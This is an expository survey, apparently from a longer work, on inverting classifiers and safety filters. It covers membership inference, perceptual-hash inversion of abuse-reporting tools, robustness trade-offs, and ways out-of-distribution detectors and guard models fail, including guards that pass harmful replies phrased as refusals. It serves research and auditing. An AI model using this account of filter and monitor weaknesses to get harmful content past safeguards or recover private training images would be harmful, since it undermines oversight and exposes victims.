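Inverting a classifier means working backwards from the model to its training data, or to inputs it has processed. Robust classifiers might be easier to invert because their gradients resemble real features. That would matter for safety filters, because their training data can include private photographs or images that are illegal to possess. But "inversion" covers four aims, and robustness does not affect them all in the same way.

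### Four aims

The most studied inversion attacks try to produce a typical member of a class, such as a face that a recognition system would assign to a certain person. Attackers usually need the model's weights because they follow its input gradients. The difference-of-scores identity implies that an ideal classifier supplies only what distinguishes the class, so everything else must come from another source. A generator trained on public images can supply the rest, as the diffusion model does in classifier guidance.

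An attacker may instead want to rebuild one input from the model's outputs for it. The attacker needs the logits or probabilities for that input, but not the weights. The identity describes how the output changes near an input, not how many other inputs share the same output. A two-class filter returns a single number, which countless inputs share, while an ImageNet classifier returns 1,000 numbers.

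Recovering training examples is harder, and normally requires access to the classifier's weights. An ideal classifier depends only on the distribution of the data, so it stores nothing about individual examples, but one that has memorised its training set may reveal them. For a finite set of images, the best denoiser returns a weighted average of those images, and at low noise nearly all the weight is on the image nearest the noisy input. If a filter fitted its noisy training set perfectly, the gradient of its logit, multiplied by the noise variance, would therefore be roughly the nearest harmful training image minus the nearest harmless one at low noise. Real networks do not fit their data that closely, so only experiments can show how much they reveal.

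The last aim is membership inference, determining whether a given example was in the training set. If the set came from a hospital, membership reveals that someone was a patient there. The attacker already has the example and needs only the model's output for it, preferably the probabilities, though the predicted label alone can be enough. An ideal classifier would behave the same way on training examples and new ones, so the attacker could only guess.

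### Typical members of a class

*Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble et al., 2019) compared one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with two ordinary ones. Each inversion started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient of one class's logit. An ordinary Wide ResNet classified the image as a bird after 3 steps. The robust network, which had the same architecture, needed 1,136 steps, but its images were clearer and showed a single subject.

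The backgrounds also fit the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues that an ideal gradient leaves out whatever is unrelated to the label. The robust network's images of planes, deer and trucks included skies, grass and roads, which are common in photographs of those classes. Dogs appear in more varied places in the training data, and the network's images of them mostly had plain backgrounds in contrasting colours.

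However, these images are not typical. The robust network gave its synthetic bird a logit of 44, while training images averaged 7. As in the one-dimensional filter, increasing the logit without also using the overall score moves images past the data. Mejia and colleagues describe their attacks as extracting training data, and report that the robust network's images were closer to the nearest training image than the ordinary Wide ResNet's were (an average distance of 82 against 97). But a generic bird can be close to a training image without being a copy of it, so the experiment is better evidence about class members than about particular training images.

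Newer attacks make up for the missing score by searching only among the images that a generator can produce. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why this works so well. Each step can change the image only in directions that the generator is able to follow, so the off-manifold part of the classifier's gradient drops out. The researchers define an alignment score,

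length of the gradient's projection onto those directions / length of the gradient,

and find that ordinary face classifiers score only slightly higher than a random direction would. They then fine-tuned a face classifier to align its gradients with an estimate of the image manifold, and attacked several versions of it. In the table, success is the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier assigns to the intended person.

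| Alignment score | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (ordinary) | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Nearly doubling the alignment between the gradients and the manifold raised attack success by less than three percentage points, and increasing the alignment further reduced success by eleven points. Peng's team suggests that too much alignment makes the classifier generalise less well, which leaves less for an attacker to find. Even at the highest alignment score, only about 16% of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold.

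An attacker can also reduce the noise in an ordinary network's gradients by averaging them over altered copies of each image, so noisy gradients don't make a network safe from inversion. Peng and colleagues used this method to raise the attack success rate against an ordinary 18-layer ResNet from 81.5% to 93.8%.

### Two judges, two answers

The most direct test of robust training is in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, which attacks 152-layer ResNets trained to recognise faces. The researchers evaluated each reconstruction with two networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They also measured how far the reconstructions were from the person's real photographs, using the internal features of FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network. The table shows results for FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs.

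| Training of the attacked network | Accuracy | Success, ordinary judge | Success, robust judge | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarial, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

Adversarial training appears to protect privacy when leakage is measured with the ordinary judge, but appears to roughly double leakage when the robust judge is used on the same images. Each judge probably gives higher scores to images from networks that rely on the same kinds of features as it does. The researchers therefore don't treat either measurement as the truth, but they conclude that the usual test understates leakage from robust networks.

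The FaceNet distances are also inconclusive. The weaker robust network's reconstructions were closest to the real photographs, and the stronger one's were furthest away. When the researchers adapted the attack to each network, the distance for the ordinary network fell to 0.712, while the distance for the weaker robust network stayed at 0.758. By this measure, the adapted attack recovered more from the ordinary network. Robust training evidently changes which facial features an attacker recovers, but it is less clear that it increases the total amount recovered.

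### Privacy at the price of fragility

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) argue in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* that several defences against inversion work by making classifiers rely on features that people cannot see, which also makes the classifiers easier to fool. Across 18 face classifiers, with and without such defences, a formula based on clean accuracy and accuracy under attack predicted the success of inversion with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

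But the attacks in this formula were extremely small. The largest changed each pixel value by 0.0025 of the brightness range, which is less than one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. At the usual limit of about 8/255, almost all the classifiers scored zero. The correlation was therefore found among classifiers that were nearly all fragile, and it may not extend to networks that are robust in the usual sense.

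An experiment by Torp and colleagues supports the causal claim. They trained ten networks, half of them with an extra loss term that rewards classifying an image by an imperceptible perturbation instead of by the visible picture. This is roughly the reverse of adversarial training. The extra term cut the success rate of inversion from 84% to 6.5%.

The adaptive study tested this method and others after changing the attack's loss function and step size. The table shows some of the FaceScrub results, measured with the ordinary judge.

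| Defence | Accuracy | Standard attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Limiting the information in internal features | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| Training only part of the network on private data | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Training labels that disrupt the attack's gradients | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Planting decoys for the attack | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| Rewarding fragile features | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

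Most of the defences had looked better than they were because researchers had tested them with one fixed attack. Some defences against adversarial examples had looked strong because of the same mistake. Rewarding fragile features still worked and barely reduced accuracy on this dataset (on another, CelebA, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.9%). But this defence would make a content filter exceptionally easy to fool, which for most filters is a far more pressing danger than inversion.

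With the adapted attacks and the robust judge, the same kind of formula also worked moderately well for defences and training methods that the researchers had not used to fit it. R² was 0.74, and the typical error was about 16 percentage points. The alignment score of Peng's team did much worse on those models, with an R² of 0.09. The researchers note that alignment depends on the path a particular attack takes. Robustness is thus a rough guide to how easily someone can invert a face classifier, but aligned gradients have not been shown to be the reason.

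### Rebuilding a particular input

*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* trains a generator to turn the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier back into the image that produced them. The attack does not use gradients. The paper applies it to an adversarially trained 152-layer ResNet and an ordinary one, using images of 64 by 64 pixels, and tests it on images that neither the classifiers nor the generators were trained on.

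Four people compared the reconstructions of 64 images with the originals and judged the robust network's version closer in 76.5% of comparisons. The robust network's reconstructions were also closer by LPIPS, the measure of visual difference that Srinivas and colleagues also used, with a score of 0.314 against 0.376 for the ordinary network. Since the method does not use input gradients, the robust network's logits must themselves contain more recoverable detail, which is a separate effect from having gradients that are easier to follow. The reconstructions kept colours, textures and the general scene, but lost exact positions, the number of objects and whether the picture was mirrored.

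The comparison involved only one robust network, and LPIPS doesn't always match human judgment. It gave slightly better scores to an older reconstruction method that the same four people rejected in 87.5% of comparisons. Still, the difference between robust and ordinary logits was large enough to see at a glance.

Publishing probabilities instead of logits would, in principle, hide little. Converting 1,000 logits to probabilities removes only the offset they share, which leaves 999 independent numbers. Rounding the probabilities or returning only the top label would remove far more information. Most safety filters return so little that this kind of inversion is a minor concern. Stored activations could reveal more, because a probe's input contains thousands of numbers while its output is a single number.

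### Memorised examples and membership

Two experiments by Torp's team help distinguish producing a likeness of someone from recovering a stored photograph. In one, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training photographs at random. The network memorised 99.6% of them, but inversion failed completely. The identity predicts this failure because, under random labels, every class has the same distribution, so the class-conditional score equals the overall score and the ideal gradient is zero. Yet the network had stored something about the individual photographs, since it could not otherwise have reproduced their random labels.

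In the other experiment, the researchers deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training. Attackers could still produce faces that a separate classifier assigned to the right person 59% of the time, compared with 63% for a network of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. The network never received the deleted pixels, so the attacker's generator, which had learned what faces look like from other people's photographs, must have filled them in. A high success rate in these face studies therefore means that an attacker obtained a recognisable likeness, but it does not show that any training photograph leaked.

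Membership inference depends on memorisation. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six methods of robust training and found that all six raised the risk of membership inference. The attack guesses that an image was in the training set if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. It was right 57.4% of the time for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 50% for random guessing. For an adversarially trained network, it was right 75.7% of the time when it used the model's confidence on an adversarially perturbed copy of each image. On a small set of face photographs, the attack's advantage over guessing was 4.5 times as large for a network trained with one of the robust methods as for an ordinary network.

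The cause is overfitting. Adversarial training makes predictions stable around each training image, but much of that stability does not carry over to new images. The robust CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on 96.1% of training images and only 46.6% of test images. An attacker who saw nothing but verdicts on the attacked copies could guess "member" whenever the verdict was correct. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the guess would be right at a rate of

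50% + (96.1% − 46.6%) / 2 = 74.7%,

which is almost as good as using the confidence. (Making the attacked copies normally takes the weights.) None of this involves knowledge of the density, so it is no evidence that the classifier has become a generative model.

If overfitting is the cause, robust training should not always harm privacy. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proves for a simple case with normally distributed data that adversarial training can widen or narrow the gap between training and test loss, depending on the size of the perturbations and of the training set. Experiments on image datasets showed the same dependence. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compares several forms of adversarial training on three datasets and also concludes that greater robustness does not necessarily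 mean more leakage. Recent robust classifiers also train on millions of generated images, which should reduce overfitting to the real ones.

Average success rates can hide serious risks to individuals. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, introduced a risk score for each training example because an attacker can identify the most exposed examples as training data with high confidence. They also found that existing defences were weaker than reported. Access to a model's internals makes attacks stronger still. The attack in *LeakBoost* (2026) uses this access to raise the chance of ranking a random member of the training set above a random non-member from 53–62% to 81–88%.

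The standard protection is differentially private training, which adds noise to the training updates so that no single example influences the model much. It tends to lower accuracy, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) warns that it can also weaken adversarial robustness. A developer who wants a filter to be both private and robust may therefore have to give up some of each.

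### Inverting content filters

People have inverted content filters since at least 2016, when Gabriel Goh synthesised images from Yahoo's open-source nudity classifier. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) synthesised images to match written prompts using CLIP, which several of the filters in *UnsafeBench* are built on. Some of the images were sexually explicit even though the prompt was only a celebrity's name or an innocuous phrase such as "a beautiful landscape".

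This information is useful to auditors. CLIP apparently associates some people's names with explicit content, and a filter built on it could inherit the association and block harmless pictures of them. Kazemi and colleagues also used inverted images to find gender biases. Inversion might similarly reveal that a weapons filter had learned to rely on the white backgrounds of shop catalogues, just as inverting the robust network of Mejia's team produced planes with skies behind them. Robust filters especially suit this kind of audit because their plain gradients are easier to interpret.

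An inverted image can suggest what a classifier relies on, but it doesn't prove it. The image exaggerates whatever raises the logit, and some of its content may come from the generator, if one was used. An auditor who suspects that a filter relies on white backgrounds should add them to harmless photographs and check whether the logit rises.

Whether the same images help someone with bad intentions depends on what else that person has. Bayes' rule gives a limit for an ideal filter:

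p(x | harmful) / p(x) = p(harmful | x) / p(harmful) ≤ 1 / p(harmful).

Suppose one in a hundred images from an available generator is harmful. Guiding the generator with a safety filter can then make a harmful image at most 100 times as likely. Someone could do as well by generating a few hundred images and keeping the harmful ones. Inverting a filter therefore adds little for nudity or gore, which openly available generators can readily produce.

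If the generator produces certain material once in a billion images, the limit is a billion, and the person could learn things from the filter that they would struggle to find elsewhere. The main exceptions are thus filters trained on material that public generators have not learned, such as secret documents, private photographs or images of child abuse. A reconstructed image of child abuse may itself be illegal and may resemble a real victim, so even an auditor may have no lawful way to view it. By contrast, recovering the synthetic prompts behind Anthropic's early probes would reveal something about the company's rules but would not expose anyone's private data.

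Keeping the weights secret makes inversion harder but doesn't rule it out. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) reports successful reconstructions from image-search networks without access to their weights.

### Hashes of abuse images

Platforms usually detect known abuse images by comparing perceptual hashes, without a classifier trained on the images. Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel does, a perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone crops or recompresses a picture. This tolerance is a form of robustness, and it requires the hash to depend on what the picture looks like.

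Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, lets people report intimate images taken of them before they turned 18. The image stays on the user's device, and participating platforms receive only its hash. The service tells users that nobody can recreate an image from its hash. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim with ordinary portraits of celebrities. It recovered approximate faces from the hashes of all four functions it tested, including PDQ, which the service uses. Many of the reconstructions showed the right hair colour, hair length and face shape.

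Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. Their inversion method failed on varied photographs. It had some success with faces and handwritten digits, but only for Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA hash, and the reconstructed faces were not recognisable as the original people. PhotoDNA's hash is the longest of the three they tested, at 1,152 bits, compared with 256 for PDQ and 96 for Apple's NeuralHash.

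Part of the disagreement is about the kind of image. Portraits all have a similar layout, and a generator trained only on faces will turn any hash into a face, so a realistic result by itself is weaker evidence than matching details such as hair length. Athalye, in *Inverting PhotoDNA*, obtained thumbnail-quality copies of varied photographs, with better results when the training images resembled the target. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, also recovered rough shapes, and they consider Microsoft's claim of irreversibility disproved. It seems safe to conclude that PhotoDNA hashes leak the rough content of an image, but whether someone could identify an unknown person from a hash is still in dispute.

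Hawkes and colleagues recommend guarding hashes almost as carefully as the images, and matching them with cryptographic methods that keep them hidden from the platforms. Madden and colleagues propose flipping some of the bits at random, and flipping 10% made reconstructed faces look quite different from the originals. However, this makes matching less reliable. Common edits typically change less than 10% of a hash's bits, while two unrelated images usually differ in more than 30%. If a service flips 10% of the bits in one of the two hashes, those thresholds become about 18% and 34%, which leaves a smaller margin between an edited copy and a different picture.

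## Failures that robustness does not remove or makes worse

A robust filter can give wrong verdicts even when nobody is attacking it. Robust training causes one kind of error, the loss of fine detail. Other errors, such as false confidence on unfamiliar inputs, arise because the filter learns a posterior instead of a density, and training on noise does not fix them. Researchers have demonstrated some of these failures in safety classifiers, but the evidence for the rest comes from other image networks or from arithmetic.

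### Lost detail

Noise blurs the differences between classes along with everything else. In the one-dimensional filter, harmful inputs centre on +1 and harmless ones on −1, each with variance 1, and the best rule is to flag every positive number. Adding noise of variance σ² raises both variances to 1 + σ², and the rule is then right with probability

Φ(1 / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve to the left of z. This gives 84% without noise, 76% at a noise variance of 1 and 67% at a variance of 4. Those are accuracies on noisy inputs. On clean inputs the rule is still right 84% of the time, because the boundary stays at zero.

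In other cases the noise also removes the boundary. Suppose that harmful inputs fill the band between −0.5 and +0.5, harmless ones lie outside it, and a base classifier labels all of them correctly. Under randomized smoothing with noise of standard deviation 1, only 38% of the noisy copies of an input at 0 fall inside the band, and the share is smaller for any other input. The majority verdict is therefore "harmless" everywhere, so the smoothed filter is perfectly stable but misses every harmful input.

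*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers of handwritten digits for this kind of error. The researchers wanted small edits that change a digit's true class but not the classifier's verdict, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to look more like it, within a fixed limit. The researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

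When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 of the brightness range, 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the handmade ones changed the label people gave the image. On the successful automatic edits, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust networks. For three of those five, the edits went beyond the changes the defence was designed to withstand.

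A proof guaranteed that one network would give at least 87% of test digits their original label under any change within the 0.4 limit. Consistent with the proof, the network kept the original label on 96% of the automatically edited digits, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of those digits and on 12% of the handmade edits. The proof was valid, but it covered changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

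More robustness made the problem worse. As Tramèr and colleagues raised the limit used in adversarial training, the networks agreed with people less often on the edited digits. Even a network trained with a limit of 0.2 was more prone to these errors than an ordinary one when the edits were 0.3 or larger. Jacobsen (2019) reports the same comparison between robust and undefended classifiers in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Srinivas and colleagues described a related case, in which excessively robust networks stop responding to changes along the data manifold.

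Standard tests do not reveal the problem, since all the networks compared were 99% accurate on unedited digits. Tramèr's team attributes it to how people assemble datasets. The number of bright pixels is a poor definition of an 8, but it predicts the label fairly well in this tidy collection of centred digits, and small changes to the pixels barely affect it. Robust training favours such features. Training on shifted and rotated digits makes them less useful and brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

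A better distance measure would avoid the trade-off only if it always placed an input closer to members of its own class than to members of any other class. The researchers prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because with it one could classify any input by its nearest labelled example.

In one ImageNet photograph, a change of length 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. A random change of that length is invisible. Current certificates for photographs rarely go beyond a radius of 3, so they do not cover this edit, but smaller objects need smaller changes. A change of length 2.9 (0.17 times the square root of 300) can erase a knife that covers 100 pixels and differs from its background by 0.17 in each colour channel. A filter certified to a radius of 3 on such a photograph must classify it the same way with and without the knife.

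Ordinary networks are also insensitive to some content that matters. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards exactly. Its final layer contains as many numbers as the image, but the classification depends on only 1,000 of them, the logits. They combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, yet the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They found approximately the same failure in a standard 152-layer ResNet.

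Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and train the main network to keep information about the label out of those numbers. Robust training may also help with this version of the problem, since Tramèr's team cites evidence that images of different classes seldom have nearly identical logits in a robust network. Robustness can thus make a network sensitive to more of an image overall but less sensitive to small changes that alter the image's class.

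In text, removing the word "not" from "Do not give this medicine to children" turns a warning into dangerous advice. At the 90% deletion rate that Huang's team used in some experiments, one edit can shift a label's share of the votes by at most 10 percentage points. If 65% of the votes for the warning are "harmless", the dangerous advice gets at least 55%, so the filter passes it too. That safety filters fail this way is an inference from results on digits and from the arithmetic of smoothing.

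### Confidence far from the data

The one-dimensional filter gave a probability of harm of nearly 100% at an input of 10, far from all the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that deep networks with ReLU units also become highly confident far from the data. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 100%. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same slopes in that region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only delays the effect.

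Training on noisy inputs does not prevent this, even in an ideal classifier. With a finite training set, the density of each noisy class is an average of equally wide bell curves, one centered on each example. Far out in almost any direction, the training example furthest in that direction accounts for nearly all the density, so its class gets nearly all the probability. With one harmful example at +1, one harmless example at −1 and noise of variance 1, the logit at y is 2y, so the odds at y = 10 are about 500 million to one in favor of "harmful".

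Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. But Hein's team scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then moved the pixels back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. Activations generally have no fixed range, so the theorem may matter more for probes.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first fills half of each training batch with noise images and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. The second also searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and lowers its confidence there. The table shows average confidence in the top class for networks trained on CIFAR-10. A value of 10% would mean the network had no preference among the ten classes.

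| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise images | With worst-case noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The second remedy worked well on noise and on images of house numbers, without reducing accuracy. It did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look like those in CIFAR-10 but show different kinds of objects. A safety filter is more likely to receive unfamiliar inputs like these than random noise.

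Later methods guarantee this improvement. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) proves that its classifier's predictions are close to uniform beyond a stated distance from the training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a second network that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and proves that confidence falls as inputs move away from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) adds a class whose logit outgrows all the others far from the data.

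The one-dimensional filter shows how an extra class can work. "Harmful" has the logit y, "harmless" has the logit 0, and the new class, "unfamiliar", has the logit y²/4 − 3. At y = 1, adding the new class lowers the probability of harm only from 73% to 72%. At y = 10, "unfamiliar" has a logit of 22 and "harmful" has a logit of 10, so the probability of harm is less than one in 100,000. An operator would still have to decide what to do with unfamiliar inputs, and guarantees about distant inputs do not help with inputs like the CIFAR-100 photographs.

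The closest demonstration of false confidence in a safety classifier comes from Sahoo and colleagues. They tested a toxicity filter under simulated embedding drift, and the filter was highly confident in most of its errors.

### Density as an alarm

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found a serious problem with using a model's density to flag improbable inputs. If a monitor had a density as well as a posterior, its operator could send those inputs to a person and ignore the classifier's verdict on them. Some hybrid models that both classify and generate do provide a density, so this looks like a practical benefit of turning a classifier into a generative model.

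Glow, a generative model that computes densities exactly, assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images, even though it was trained only on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images needed 3.46 bits per pixel value on average and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over 3,072 pixel values the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, so the density was typically higher for a house number by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same ordering, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow did not help. The effect also occurred with other pairs of datasets, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

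A model can assign a higher density to foreign inputs than to training inputs even if it has learned the training distribution correctly. Suppose that distribution is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions. The log density of an input is then a constant minus half its squared length. Inputs from the training distribution have an average squared length of 3,072. Foreign inputs with the same mean but a variance of 0.8 have an average squared length of 2,458, so their log density is higher by 307 on average.

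Pictures of house numbers resemble the foreign inputs in this example. Their average pixel values are close to those of CIFAR-10, and their variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick's team derived an approximate formula that predicts a higher density for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, whatever weights the model has learned. Fading pictures towards grey also raised their density, and images of a single colour had the highest density of all. An alarm triggered by low density would therefore tend to miss low-contrast pictures, even when their content is unfamiliar.

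The difficulty is that the most probable point need not resemble anything the model would generate. In the 3,072-dimensional bell curve, the density peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 away from it (the square root of 3,072), because there is so much more space at that distance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose an alarm that reacts to densities that are either too low or too high. For a batch of M inputs it computes

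| average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training data |

and flags the batch if the difference is larger than almost all those found in batches of held-out familiar data.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this test caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It is less useful when an operator has to judge uploads one at a time. It also fails when foreign inputs have densities similar to those of familiar inputs. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the densities of faces and CIFAR-10 images overlapped so closely that the test could not separate them. With the CIFAR-10 model, the test caught only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

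*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes another way to account for volume. A learned density can have a peak around simple images that is very high but so narrow that it contains almost no probability. In one dimension, a density of 1,000 over an interval of length one millionth contains a probability of only 0.001. The paper's method accepts an input only if its density is high and the model's data manifold has many dimensions around that input, which indicates that the region has meaningful volume. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the fundamental causes of the paradox as unresolved.

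These experiments used object photographs, faces and digits, so we can only infer that a density alarm would be misleading in a safety monitor. The problem would affect any monitor that treats high density as proof that an input is familiar.

### Detecting unfamiliar images in 2025 and 2026

Most detectors of unfamiliar images use an existing classifier's logits or internal features rather than a generative model. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this cannot work reliably, because classifiers are not trained to learn what distinguishes their classes from everything else. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on planes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to detect that pictures of dogs belonged to none of those classes. A standard detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.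 The network could learn to tell cats from planes and trucks without learning features that separate cats from dogs.

Uncertain predictions are no better a sign that an input is foreign, because a familiar input may be ambiguous and a foreign one may clearly resemble one class more than the others. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models, ensembles and training with examples of foreign data do not remove the basic mismatch. They think generative models have limitations too.

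Detectors work well when foreign images are very different from valid ones, and badly when they are similar. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a small freshwater fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. They set each detector to accept 95% of valid photographs. With one strong classifier, the best of 21 detectors for each test accepted 1.2% of the foreign images in a set of plant photographs, 16.9% in a carefully checked older benchmark and 65.0% in the new one.

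The best model accepted 51.2% of the new photographs. It compared each image with written labels, which included the ImageNet classes and a long list of similar things that a language model had suggested. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the foreign objects, the same image model accepted only 6.0%. Its features could therefore distinguish the photographs, but someone had to know in advance what to look for. Developers of safety filters have the same problem with new kinds of harm.

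Large general-purpose image models have not solved the problem either. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested detectors based on CLIP, a network used in several image safety filters, on industrial pictures of almonds. CLIP did poorly both at classifying the familiar pictures and at detecting unfamiliar ones.

Robust training does not reliably help with detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), standard detectors applied to a robust CIFAR-100 network still accepted roughly half of the out-of-distribution images when set to accept 95% of in-distribution ones.

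An attacker can also target the detector itself, by altering a foreign image so that it passes as familiar or a familiar one so that it is flagged as foreign. Random noise helps against these attacks. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, make noisy copies of each image, run an existing detector on all of them and take the median result. They also measure how much the results vary between copies, which tends to be more for foreign images. On CIFAR-10 without attacks, the median alone scored 0.84 on average across six foreign datasets, and the variation alone scored 0.70. Under attack, combining the two beat earlier methods by as much as 0.40. More noise makes the detector harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images, as it does for a smoothed classifier.

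### The wrong base rate

Every logit of a filter includes the same constant, the log odds of harm in its training data. This constant is zero if the training set has equal shares of harmful and harmless examples. But if 1 in 10,000 inputs is harmful when the filter is in use, the constant should be log(1/9,999), or about −9.2. An operator has to subtract 9.2 from every logit before converting it to a true probability. A logit of 5, which the filter converts to 99.3%, becomes −4.2, or about 1.5%. The probability is this low because harmless inputs are 9,999 times as numerous as harmful ones, while this input is only 148 times as common among harmful inputs as among harmless ones.

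When harmful inputs are rare, even a filter with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful inputs but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

The correction leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, so it cannot make a filter better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. It only shows how high a logit must be before harm is likely. The original logit must reach 9.2 for a corrected probability of 50%, and robust training makes such logits rarer. In the one-dimensional filter without noise, the logit is 2y, and about 1 harmful input in 6,400 reaches 9.2. With noise of variance 1, the logit is only y and the classes overlap more, so about 1 noisy harmful input in 300 million reaches it. Real classes are usually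 much easier to separate, but heavy noise also weakens the evidence that distinguishes them.

In a two-stage monitor, each stage needs its own correction. If the filter just described were the first stage, about 1 in 106 of the inputs it passed on would be harmful. A second stage trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs from that group would have to subtract 4.7 from its logits instead of 9.2. The correction is exact only if training and use differ solely in the mix of classes. If the harmful or harmless inputs themselves change, no constant can correct the logits.

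This failure follows from Bayes' rule for any safety classifier whose output people read as a probability, so no experiment is needed to show it. Operators who set their thresholds on real traffic avoid its worst effects, but a sudden rise in attacks may make those thresholds wrong.

### What the developers collected

The ideal filter is ideal for the examples its developers collected and the labels they gave them, including any accidental patterns. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes such a pattern in data for guard models, which check a chatbot's replies. In the public training set WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts are refusals, all labeled "harmless". Most refusals are harmless, but these data don't train a guard to detect replies that sound like refusals and also contain something harmful. In tests of finished guards, the strength of their tendency to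 treat refusal-like replies as harmless was consistent with the pattern in their training data.

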